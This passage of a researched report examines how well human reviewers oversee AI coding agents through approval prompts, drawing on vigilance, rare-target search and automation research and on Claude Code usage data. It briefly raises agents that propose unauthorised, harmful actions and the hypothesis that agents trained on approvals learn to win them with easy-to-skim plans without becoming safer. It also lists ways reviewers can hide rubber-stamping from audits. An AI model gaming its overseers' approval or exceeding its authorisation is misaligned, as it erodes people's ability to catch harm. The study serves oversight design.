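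This is the finding that matters most for AI agents, because an agent has always chosen the action by the time it asks for approval. If a tool reads the error messages, reports that a full disk caused the failure and leaves the engineer to decide what to delete, it stays on the safer side of the boundary. An agent that proposes a deletion command has crossed it, because the engineer never has to work out what to do, even though nothing happens until they approve.

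However, the −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and some of the meta-analysts had run both. The participants also had to take over a task that the machine could no longer do, whereas a reviewer has to notice that a working agent has proposed something harmful. The analysts' measure of awareness is closer to the reviewer's task because it counts cases where people followed bad advice without noticing, but its correlation was only −0.29. The meta-analysis gives good reason to suspect that approving an agent's choices is harder than making one's own, but it doesn't show how much harder.

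### Whether the finding holds for experts

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about complex workplaces. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students doing laboratory tasks. The other four used military personnel, air traffic controllers or airline pilots, and most of the correlations in those experiments were zero. More automation improved the pilots' normal performance and worsened that of military personnel who were new to the task. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers tested manual work after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

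Jamieson and Skraaning studied licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator, using four levels of automation that varied how much of the operating procedures it carried out. The level of automation had no effect on the operators' normal performance or workload, and their awareness rose substantially with more automation. In their later paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they tested the lumberjack effect directly with expert operators in a nuclear simulator and concluded that the trade-off was absent.

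Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, arguing that the simulation, the measures and the results all limited what anyone could conclude. Their objection has some force, because the nuclear results that Jamieson and Skraaning set beside the meta-analysis include no figure for manual performance after a breakdown, which is where the lumberjack effect should cause harm. A finding of no effect can also mean that a study was too small to detect one.

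Neither side has much evidence on experts whose automation has failed, so a team with experienced engineers can't assume it is safe or unsafe. Nuclear operators are a favourable case because they are licensed for the plant they supervise and keep practising in simulators. Few people who approve an agent's commands have had comparable training in judging them.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that designers can predict much about how people will perform from a level of automation. They cite a US aviation report on airlines that had written rigid automation levels into their policies. After using these levels, several of the airlines let pilots choose whatever combination of features suited the situation. This is a reason to examine the reviewers in an approval step directly instead of inferring their state from its design.

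Showing people what the automation is doing may help less with agents than with simpler machines. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that such displays helped when the automation controlled individual components of a plant. They did not reproduce this benefit in a further experiment on automation that carried out whole procedures, and they advise caution about extending the transparency principle to automation that behaves like an agent.

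### The Patriot crews

The Patriot missile crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, during the Iraq War, could veto a launch but had little basis for judging whether they should, partly because they had only 15 seconds to decide.

Patriot's software classifies each object its radar tracks and contains rules for deciding what to attack. Operators can run it in a semi-automatic mode or an automatic mode, in which the system conducts the engagement and the crew monitors it. According to Hawley and colleagues, who worked on the system's human side at the US Army Research Laboratory, the automatic mode succeeded against Iraqi ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars. They attribute the friendly-fire incidents to the system misclassifying objects it was tracking.

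A crew could veto such a mistake, but they would do so only if they had reason to doubt the software's classification. To disagree with it, they would have needed their own understanding of the airspace, including which friendly aircraft might be flying there and how a missile would behave. People have little occasion to develop that understanding when the system is usually right.

The crews' training did not make up for this. The official boards of inquiry criticised it for emphasising "rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Hawley and colleagues describe much of the training as learning to respond to one sign with one action, with little thought in between. That works as long as the sign is correct. If the display labels a friendly aircraft as a missile, a crew trained this way will treat it as a missile.

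They divide the knowledge needed into facts and rules, the ability to judge what a situation calls for, and the steps for carrying out a decision. Patriot training covered the facts and the steps but spent too little time on judgment. A company could easily train its reviewers the same way, so that an engineer knows the security policy and how to refuse a command but has never practiced working out whether a command makes sense for a given project.

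Hawley and colleagues recommend long, supervised practice with realistic scenarios and feedback. They cite research in which highly skilled people kept track of a situation with less effort and picked it up again faster after an interruption. Both abilities would help someone moving between six agents. But Hawley and colleagues analyzed accidents and training rather than running an experiment, and nobody can say how many lives better training alone would have saved.

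### Losing the skill to judge

Reading a log can restore a reviewer's awareness, and a surprise can make them start checking again, but neither restores knowledge that has faded. Hawley and colleagues note that pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls lose proficiency, and that regular simulator sessions are the usual remedy. But trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of.

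In 2025, Budzyń and co-workers reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison covered 1,443 patients and 19 experienced doctors.

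The study does not prove that AI caused the decline. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so the patients, the workload or something else at the centres may have changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years, and the doctors may have kept their ability but searched less actively once they were used to the markings. They also performed every examination themselves rather than approving an agent's actions. A reviewer who no longer does the underlying work at all might lose more.

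Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make the broadest claim about skill, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that supervising agents takes sustained attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the field, and that long use of automation wears these down. Current agents, they say, make this worse by producing more material than anyone can follow while asking for one approval after another. They add that a company may treat approvals as a sign of success and train its agents on them. Tired reviewers would then reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and the agents would get better at winning approval without becoming safer.

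This position paper contains no original experiments, and the evidence it cites varies from one step to the next.

| Step in the argument | Main evidence | Does it come from people overseeing agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers stop paying attention to what they approve | Users' and companies' accounts of approval fatigue | Yes, but mostly as personal reports |
| Experienced developers judge by shortcuts | A study by Dhanorkar and co-workers of people using coding agents | Yes |
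| Long use of AI weakens critical thinking and skill | Research on other automation and on chatbots, including essay writing | No |
| Approvals train agents to be easier to approve | A hypothesis, based partly on research into flattering chatbots | No |

The study by Dhanorkar and colleagues is the most useful for judging an approval step. Developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code they were supposed to review, which made even simple faults hard to find. Experienced developers sometimes had these problems too, particularly when they used an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

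This supports the claim that people oversee agents badly, but it doesn't show that overseeing agents reduced their skill. They may have lost skill because they handed over the work, which would happen whether or not they had to approve each action. To separate the two causes, researchers could follow three groups of developers for several months and then test them: those who approve every agent action, those who let an agent run unattended, and those who write their own code. If the first two groups declined equally, delegation would be the cause. If the developers who approved every action declined less, approving actions would be preserving some of their skill.

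Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan in progress. That is a good reason to expect the skill to be harder to learn, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. The claim about training is plausible where companies use approvals as feedback, but nobody has yet demonstrated the whole cycle.

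### Questions to ask a reviewer

A team can find out how far its reviewers are out of the loop by borrowing the method Kaber and Endsley used with their students. The team interrupts the work at random moments, hides the screen and asks the reviewer about the situation. This is easy at an approval step because the agent is already waiting for an answer. The questions below adapt the method to agents and also cover checking and skill.

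| What it tests | Question | What to compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | What has this agent changed in the past half hour? | The agent's log |
| Awareness | What problem is it working on, and what has it already tried? | The log and the original task |
| Awareness | What will it ask to do next? | Its next request |
| Checking | What did you look at before your last approval, apart from the prompt? | The record of files opened |
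| Checking | What would have made you refuse that request? | A colleague's view of whether the answer fits the request |
| Checking | What did this agent last get wrong? | Known faults in its work |
| Skill | How would you do this step yourself? | The judgment of someone who does the work by hand |
| Skill | How would you notice that this action had gone wrong, and how would you undo it? | A trial in a test environment |

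The most informative awareness question asks the reviewer to predict the agent's next request, because answering it requires knowing what the agent has done and why. But some requests are easy to guess. For example, a coding agent usually asks to run the tests after editing code. The team should therefore ask the same question of a colleague who has seen only the task and the latest request. A reviewer who predicts 14 of 20 requests correctly has learned something useful from following the session if the colleague predicts only six, but almost nothing if the colleague predicts 13.

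Even an attentive reviewer will make wrong predictions about an agent that behaves erratically, so the team should check whether someone who has just read the full log predicts any better. If not, the reviewer may be fully aware of the situation, and the agent may simply be hard to predict.

Vague answers to the questions on checking are the warning sign. A reviewer who says they would have refused "anything dangerous" has named no evidence that could have changed the decision. For the database table, a better answer would be that the engineer checked the access records and would have refused if another team's program had read the table in the past year. For the questions on skill, a demonstration is better evidence than an explanation, since people can describe a procedure they can no longer carry out.

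The team should ask about each agent separately, because the engineer may be able to describe two of the six in detail and know almost nothing about the other four. At 120 requests an hour, spread evenly, about 80 would come from those four, and the engineer would have to judge those requests from the prompt alone.

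## Estimating the effect of rare harms and repeated prompts on attention

A reviewer who knows the work and has time to read every prompt may still miss harmful requests, because harm is rare and the prompts keep coming. Psychologists have studied three effects that could cause this: people detect fewer targets the longer they keep watch, they miss more targets when targets are rare, and they stop reading dialogs they have seen many times. An approval step can produce all three in one afternoon, but they need different remedies because some weaken the reviewer's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (d′), while others raise the amount of evidence the reviewer wants before refusing (the criterion).

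### The decline over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines missed more signals the longer they watched, although they were trained and clearly motivated. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth devised. A pointer moved one step around a blank dial every second and occasionally skipped a step, and participants had to report the skips. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every 100 movements, which is also the base rate of harm in the running example.

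Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. A 30-minute break restored it completely. A telephone message urging participants to try harder also improved it sharply, but telling them in advance when to expect more signals did not. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

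Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute to 1963, when one team attributed the decline to a higher criterion and another found that d′ fell. By the late 1970s, most studies pointed to the criterion, and d′ seemed to fall mainly when events came at least once every 2.5 seconds and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard. But a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that d′ also fell in many other kinds of task.

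Some of those losses may be artefacts. Suppose a reviewer refuses 40 of 50 harmful requests and one of 50 harmless ones early in a test, then 25 of 50 harmful requests and none of 50 harmless ones later. With the standard correction for zeros, d′ falls from 2.71 to 2.33. But a reviewer who had only become more reluctant to refuse could produce the same counts. That reviewer's underlying rate of refusing harmless requests would have dropped to about 0.2%, which is too low to measure with 50 harmless requests.

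Thomson and colleagues showed the problem by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. For one group, they added the names of other creatures as lures, which produced more false alarms. When they analysed only the four-legged animals and the lures, the apparent loss of sensitivity (d′) disappeared, but the criterion still rose.

Lapses of attention can also look like a loss of d′. Suppose the discerning colleague, who refuses 80% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, starts approving a quarter of all prompts without looking. The two rates drop to 60% and 1.5%, so d′ appears to fall from 2.90 to 2.42 and c to rise from 0.61 to 0.96, even though the colleague still judges the prompts they read as well as before. When researchers reanalysed one large vigilance study with a method that separates lapses from the other two causes, the evidence for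 a loss of d′ disappeared and they found evidence for lapses instead. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur but think it goes too far to say that d′ never declines.

An approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, whereas a skipped step on Mackworth's clock is gone in a second. This should help reviewers, because Donald Broadbent concluded in a 1971 review that detection does not decline when signals persist. One request every 30 seconds is also slow by the standards of this research. This evidence comes from other tasks, but it suggests that a long session is more likely to make reviewers reluctant to refuse, or to make them approve without looking, than to make them worse at judging what they read.

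### More misses when targets are rare

Rare targets are hard to find even for someone who is fresh. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two co-workers asked people to search cluttered pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Each picture stayed in view until the person moved on, so, unlike in the clock test, the misses could not have happened because the target vanished. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for medical images. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes a later experiment with X-rays of luggage. Untrained observers looking for the same guns and knives missed about 20% of them when half the bags contained a threat and about 40% when 2% did.

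The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 X-ray cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months to keep cancer in only about 1% of the workload. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study.

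| | Cancer in about 1% of cases | Cancer in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers during normal work, and all six readers found seven of those 15 in the later session. The last two rows, calculated here from the error rates, suggest that the criterion rose and d′ may have fallen. But the fall in d′ is small enough to be chance, and treating 14 people as a single observer tends to lower d′. The two settings also differed in more than the rarity of cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since the radiologists missed more cancers in the setting where they believed they were examining real patients.

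A much larger body of laboratory work supports the criterion as the main cause. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between rare targets and targets present about half the time. Rarity raised the criterion by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect. The difference in d′ was only 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professional searchers showed the effect about as strongly as novices did. The true shift in the criterion may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported the most extreme results and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

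Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. Reviewers get similar feedback, because after nearly every approval the agent carries on and nothing bad happens. Without feedback, the effect can reverse. In some classification tasks, people began to count milder cases as targets when targets became rarer. A reviewer who never learned the outcome of an approval might therefore become more willing to refuse.

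Reviewers may be most likely to miss kinds of harm that are individually very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the paper behind that report, found that detection followed the logarithm of frequency, falling by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency. The harmful 1% of the requests an engineer reviews might include many careless deletions but only one leaked password per 2,000 requests reviewed. The engineer could then catch a respectable share of harmful requests overall while missing most of the leaks.

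Rarity doesn't always make people miss more. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that even novices were no more likely to miss a lesion when lesions were rare, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Similarly, reviewers may be no more likely to miss blatantly harmful requests when such requests are rare.

Part of the effect may be inattention rather than a changed criterion. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each completed 1,420 searches for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People's minds wandered more when targets were rare, and most of the statistical comparisons supported this wandering as the main cause of the extra misses. Some of the rival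 explanations fitted the data nearly as well, so Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably has a direct effect too.

### Habituation to repeated dialogs

Reviewers may also stop reading prompts because they have seen so many like them. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. They had apparently learned from years of such agreements to accept similar dialogs out of habit. The experiment varied the wording and buttons, not whether accepting was harmful, so it cannot provide a catch rate.

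Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users heeded most warnings about malicious sites, clicking past about a tenth of Firefox's and a quarter of Chrome's. But they clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, compared with a third of Firefox's. The design of a warning evidently matters a great deal, although the two browsers also had different users. Clicking past a warning is not always a mistake, since some warnings concern harmless sites.

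Browser warnings interrupt people only occasionally, whereas an agent can request approval all day. Zhong and colleagues report that some users turn approval prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. Salerno and colleagues warn that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust.

A reviewer who recognises a prompt by its shape and approves it without reading it gets no information from its contents, so d′ for those prompts is zero, however able the reviewer is. Habituation therefore mainly lowers d′ for the approval step as a whole, though it will also look like a higher criterion because the automatic answer is yes.

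| Effect | What probably changes at an approval step | What has helped elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Long watch | Higher criterion and more lapses | Breaks and interruptions |
| Rare harm | Higher criterion, partly through mind wandering | Short bursts of common targets, with feedback |
| Repeated dialogs | Lower d′, because prompts go unread | Distinctive warnings that appear less often |

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and co-workers tried to help people find rare targets, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only bursts of common targets helped people find more of the rare ones, but they also increased false alarms, as one would expect from a method that lowers the criterion and leaves d′ unchanged.

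### When approving almost everything is rational

A higher criterion isn't necessarily a fault. If harm is rare and easily undone, refusing on slight suspicion wastes more than it saves. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimises the total cost of errors:

best criterion (β) = (harmless requests ÷ harmful requests) × (cost of a needless refusal ÷ cost of a missed harm)

Here the criterion is a ratio, β, instead of a position, c. Refusing makes sense only when the reviewer's evidence is at least β times as likely if the request is harmful as if it is harmless. With a β of 1, the reviewer refuses as soon as the evidence favours harm at all, and with a β of 10, only once it favours harm ten to one.

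The formula for β comes from comparing two expected losses. Refusing is worthwhile when the chance that the request is harmful, times the loss from approving a harmful request, exceeds the chance that it is harmless, times the loss from refusing a harmless one. The odds of harm after reading a prompt are the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence, and β is the strength at which the two expected losses are equal.

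At a 1% base rate, there are 99 harmless requests for every harmful one. If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, β is 99 ÷ 100, or about 1. If it is only ten times as bad, β is 99 ÷ 10, or about 10. For example, if a needless refusal takes up two minutes of the engineer's time, a missed harm would take over three hours to repair in the first case and 20 minutes in the second.

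In the model with two bell curves of equal width, c = ln(β)/d′. The table applies this formula to a reviewer with a d′ of 1.77, which volunteers achieved with the ledger prompt.

| Cost of a missed harm, in needless refusals | Best β | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | All requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4% | 0.03% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 34% | 1.5% | 98.2% |
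| 100 | 0.99 | 81% | 19% | 80.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.099 | 99% | 66% | 33.4% |

A reviewer who approves 98% of requests and misses two thirds of the harmful ones may therefore be responding correctly to the consequences of each kind of error. Evans and colleagues similarly note that caution about reporting rare events is usually wise, but that the habit may serve people badly in cancer screening.

The last row shows the opposite problem. When a missed harm is as bad as 1,000 needless refusals, this reviewer ought to refuse two thirds of harmless requests, which no team would tolerate. Even the discerning colleague, with a d′ of 2.90, ought to refuse about a quarter. When the stakes are this high, the team needs a much better way to tell harmful requests from harmless ones than the reviewer's present judgment, or it should not let the agent take those actions.

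One criterion cannot suit every request, because both the base rate and the consequences of a wrong decision depend on the type of action. An engineer should need much less evidence to refuse to delete a database that has no backup than to refuse an edit to a file under version control. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable, which would give reviewers some of the information they need to set the criterion.

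The result also depends on whose losses go into the formula. The engineer loses two minutes to every needless refusal, but most of the damage from a missed harm may fall on the company or its customers. If a missed harm is as bad as 100 needless refusals for the company but only ten for the engineer, the engineer's best β is ten times the company's. It is then rational for the engineer to approve nearly everything, even though this is bad for the company. Reviewers can also misjudge the base rate. Someone who has seen no harm for months may believe that it occurs once in 1,000 requests when the true rate is once in 100, which also makes β about ten times too high.

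### Telling a high criterion from inattention

Two reviewers can have the same low catch rate for different reasons. Suppose both use the ledger and refuse 34% of harmful requests. The first reads every prompt and applies the best criterion for harms that cost ten needless refusals. The second approves 55% of prompts unread and judges the rest exactly as the volunteers did. The difference shows in how they handle blatant harm, such as a command to send customers' passwords to an unknown address. If such requests have a d′ of 4, the model predicts these rates:

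| | Reads everything, high criterion | Approves 55% unread |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful requests refused | 34% | 34% |
| Blatant harmful requests refused | 97% | 45% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1.5% | 6.4% |

Strong evidence of harm will lead a reviewer with a high criterion to object, but it has no effect on one who isn't looking. The catch rate for blatant harms is therefore the best way to distinguish a high criterion from inattention. Vigilance researchers similarly vary the strength of a signal and treat misses of even the strongest signals as lapses of attention.

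False refusals are a less reliable guide, because a distracted reviewer probably presses yes by default, which reduces false refusals just as a higher criterion does. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, by contrast, people whose minds wandered made more false alarms as well as more misses. The two reviewers in the table differ on this measure only because the second applies a lower criterion to the prompts they read.

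A reviewer might also save time by deliberately skipping prompts for actions that are easy to undo, and would then miss even blatant harm from those actions. The blatantly harmful requests should therefore be ones that would cause permanent damage if they ran. Nobody who properly weighs the consequences for the company would approve those, so repeated approvals suggest that the reviewer is inattentive or does not bear those consequences.

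### What to expect at one harmful request in 100

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were harmful, and volunteers with the ledger refused 75.8% of the harmful ones. The catch rate is likely to be lower in daily work. The ratio of harmless to harmful requests is 1 at a 50% base rate and 99 at a 1% base rate, so with the same costs the best β is 99 times as high, which means refusing less readily. A session lasted about 20 minutes and contained 12 decisions, too few for the volunteers to learn that harm is rare or to grow tired of the prompt. They also knew they were in a study of approvals.

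The size of the drop in the catch rate is much less certain. People seem to adjust less than the formula prescribes. In the breast cancer study, the radiologists' β was only about twice as high at 1% as at 50%, although they may rightly have considered a missed cancer worse in a real patient than in a test. Their c rose by 0.44. The table shows how the engineer's results with the ledger would change under several assumptions. A day again includes 9.6 harmful requests on average, and d′ stays at 1.77 for every prompt the engineer reads.

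| Assumption | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Harmful requests approved per day | Risk after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates as in the experiment | 76% | 14% | 2.3 | 0.28% |
| c rises by 0.44, as in breast screening | 60% | 6.5% | 3.8 | 0.43% |
| The same rise, and a quarter of prompts approved unread | 45% | 4.9% | 5.3 | 0.58% |
| Best criterion when a missed harm costs ten needless refusals | 34% | 1.5% | 6.3 | 0.67% |

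These scenarios are not forecasts. Looking for a tumour in an image is different from judging whether a command exceeds a user's instructions, and the assumption that a quarter of prompts are approved unread is arbitrary. But none of the three departures from the experiment is extreme, and each weakens the protection. The ledger removes 72% of the risk at the experiment's rates, but only 57% in the second row, 42% in the third and 33% in the last.

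A search of recent research found no 2026 experiment that measured how people approve agents' requests when harmful ones are rare or the session is long. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closer to ordinary work than most, simulating a day in which an assistant sorts email, manages a calendar and arranges travel. But its participants dealt with only 18 actions in about 15 minutes, half the time it takes for vigilance to decline in the clock test. Hossain and colleagues call for studies that vary how common violations are.

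Such studies would take a lot of reviewing time. At a 1% base rate, researchers need 10,000 decisions to include 100 harmful requests, which would take 92 hours at the ledger's median of 33.2 seconds per decision. Evans and colleagues avoided a similar burden by adding their cases to work that the radiologists were already doing.

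## Looking for signs of rubber-stamping in approval records

Examining approval records takes less of the reviewers' time than running an experiment, because they have already made the decisions. This only works if someone has kept the records. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 41 logged or audited what their agents did.

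The table lists seven signs that a reviewer may be approving requests without examining them (rubber-stamping). Each sign also has an innocent explanation, and a reviewer who knows which signs are being checked can avoid showing them.

| Sign in the log | What it suggests | Innocent explanation | How a reviewer can hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high approval rate | The reviewer says yes by default | Nearly all requests are harmless | Refuse a few at random |
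| Very short decision times | The reviewer does not read the prompt | The request is short or familiar | Wait before answering |
| Far fewer refusals than colleagues | The reviewer is less careful or has a higher criterion | This reviewer's agents do safer work | Aim for the team average |
| Equal refusal rates for risky and routine actions | The reviewer ignores the stakes | Other controls block the worst requests first | Refuse more risky requests at random |
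| Reviewer never opens the evidence | Decisions rest on the prompt alone | The reviewer read the file elsewhere | Open files and close them again |
| Reviewer never edits a proposal | The reviewer accepts whatever arrives | The proposals are good, or the tool allows no edits | Make trivial edits |
| Reviewer never interrupts the agent | Nobody is watching | The agent works well | Interrupt, then let it continue |

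### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which introduces an automated approver, reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. It mentions the figure in connection with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% figure is not evidence of approval fatigue, though the fatigue may well be real.

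If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. By that standard, Claude Code's users, who approve 93%, refuse too much. Out of 10,000 requests, they would refuse 700, although only 100 would be harmful. Those 700 refusals could include all of the harmful requests, for a false refusal rate of 6.1%, or none of them, for a rate of 7.1%. The approval rate would be the same in both cases.

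Nobody has published the base rate of harm for Claude Code. To test the automated approver, Anthropic used 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Anthropic says the set is small because such cases have to occur in real work before anyone can label them. That suggests they are rare, but the rate can't be calculated because Anthropic does not report how many actions the 52 came from.

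Users also refuse harmless requests for good reasons, such as preferring a different approach. The 93% covers only actions that triggered a prompt. If a user grants standing permission for all routine commands, the easiest approvals disappear from the count, and the approval rate falls even though the user is no more careful than before.

The approval rate becomes informative once a team has an estimate of the base rate, because a reviewer can't catch more harmful requests than they refuse:

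highest possible catch rate = share of requests refused ÷ base rate of harm

A reviewer's catch rate, the share of harmful requests they refused, can't exceed the percentage of all requests they refused divided by the percentage that were harmful. If 1% of last month's requests were harmful and the reviewer refused 0.2% of all requests, the catch rate was at most 20%. If the reviewer refused none, it was zero. If the reviewer refused 7%, the formula sets no limit below 100% unless more than 7% of requests were harmful.

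### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Approval rates also leave out sessions in which the user has turned off approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which drew on millions of interactions, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

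More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. In the study, a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise agents. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats this interpretation and describes oversight as changing form rather than disappearing.

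The same numbers have other possible explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also starts everyone on manual approval, so some of the shift away from it may come from people who never liked that default. The Decoder reports that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Even at their higher rate, they let 91% of turns pass without interrupting.

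The most experienced users are an unusual group, too. The study's figures on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time it was published had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before they reached 750 sessions.

The reasons for interrupting are more informative than the rate. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other common reasons were that the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements. Preventing harm is not among these five reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented it. The rise in interruptions is reasonable evidence that some experienced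 users are watching, but it doesn't show how much harm they prevent.

A low or falling rate of interruptions isn't necessarily a bad sign. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Interruptions are also only a small part of how people correct agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions recorded by open-source developers. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected in 45.7%, usually by sending a correction or reporting a failure. Counting only interruptions would miss about nine tenths of the objections. However, approval is meant to prevent harmful actions, and an objection made afterwards comes too late to do that.

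### When decision time settles the matter

Decision time is the only sign that can reveal rubber-stamping by itself. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, a large US health insurer, used software called PxDx to compare the treatment on each claim with the patient's diagnosis and flag mismatches for denial. In many states a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

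These doctors were confirming denials where an agent's reviewer confirms actions, but in both cases a machine proposes something and a person signs it.

Some reviews may have been much longer than the average of 1.2 seconds, but at most 2% of the denials could have received a minute or more, because those alone would have taken up all the review time. By the same calculation, at most 12% could have received ten seconds or more. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months. At a minute per claim, that would have taken about 2,000 hours, in a period with roughly 330 working hours.

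Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a longer reply, Cigna said that PxDx uses simple code matching, not AI, and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, that medical directors review the mismatches, and that a physician can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna also gave ProPublica four specific objections to the story, about denial of care, doctors' incentives, the savings and how widely Cigna used the system. In the objections as ProPublica reports them, Cigna does not dispute the 1.2-second figure.

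If Cigna is right that matching codes is a sound way to decide most of these claims, then the software made the decisions and the doctors' signatures added nothing. The 1.2-second figure shows that the doctors could have examined patients' files in at most a few cases, but it doesn't measure how many denials were wrong. In one case that ProPublica followed, an outside doctor later judged a denied vitamin D test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. A federal judge in California has allowed part of a class action over the system to proceed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The judge pointed to Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, but did not decide whether the reviews were adequate.

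A team can work out a similar limit for its own approval step from the length of what the reviewer has to read:

minimum plausible time = words the decision depends on ÷ reading speed

Adults read ordinary prose at about 250 words a minute. The last column of the table uses 600 words a minute to avoid accusing fast readers of rubber-stamping. Few people can read that fast with good understanding. The lengths in the table are examples.

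| Material | Words | At 250 words a minute | At 600 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line command | 15 | 3.6 s | 1.5 s |
| Prompt with restrictions and file history | 120 | 29 s | 12 s |
| Script of about 200 lines | 1,000 | 4 min | 1 min 40 s |

An engineer who approves a 120-word prompt in three seconds has not read it, but three seconds is enough to read a one-line command. A single time threshold for all requests would therefore be too strict for short ones and too lenient for long ones.

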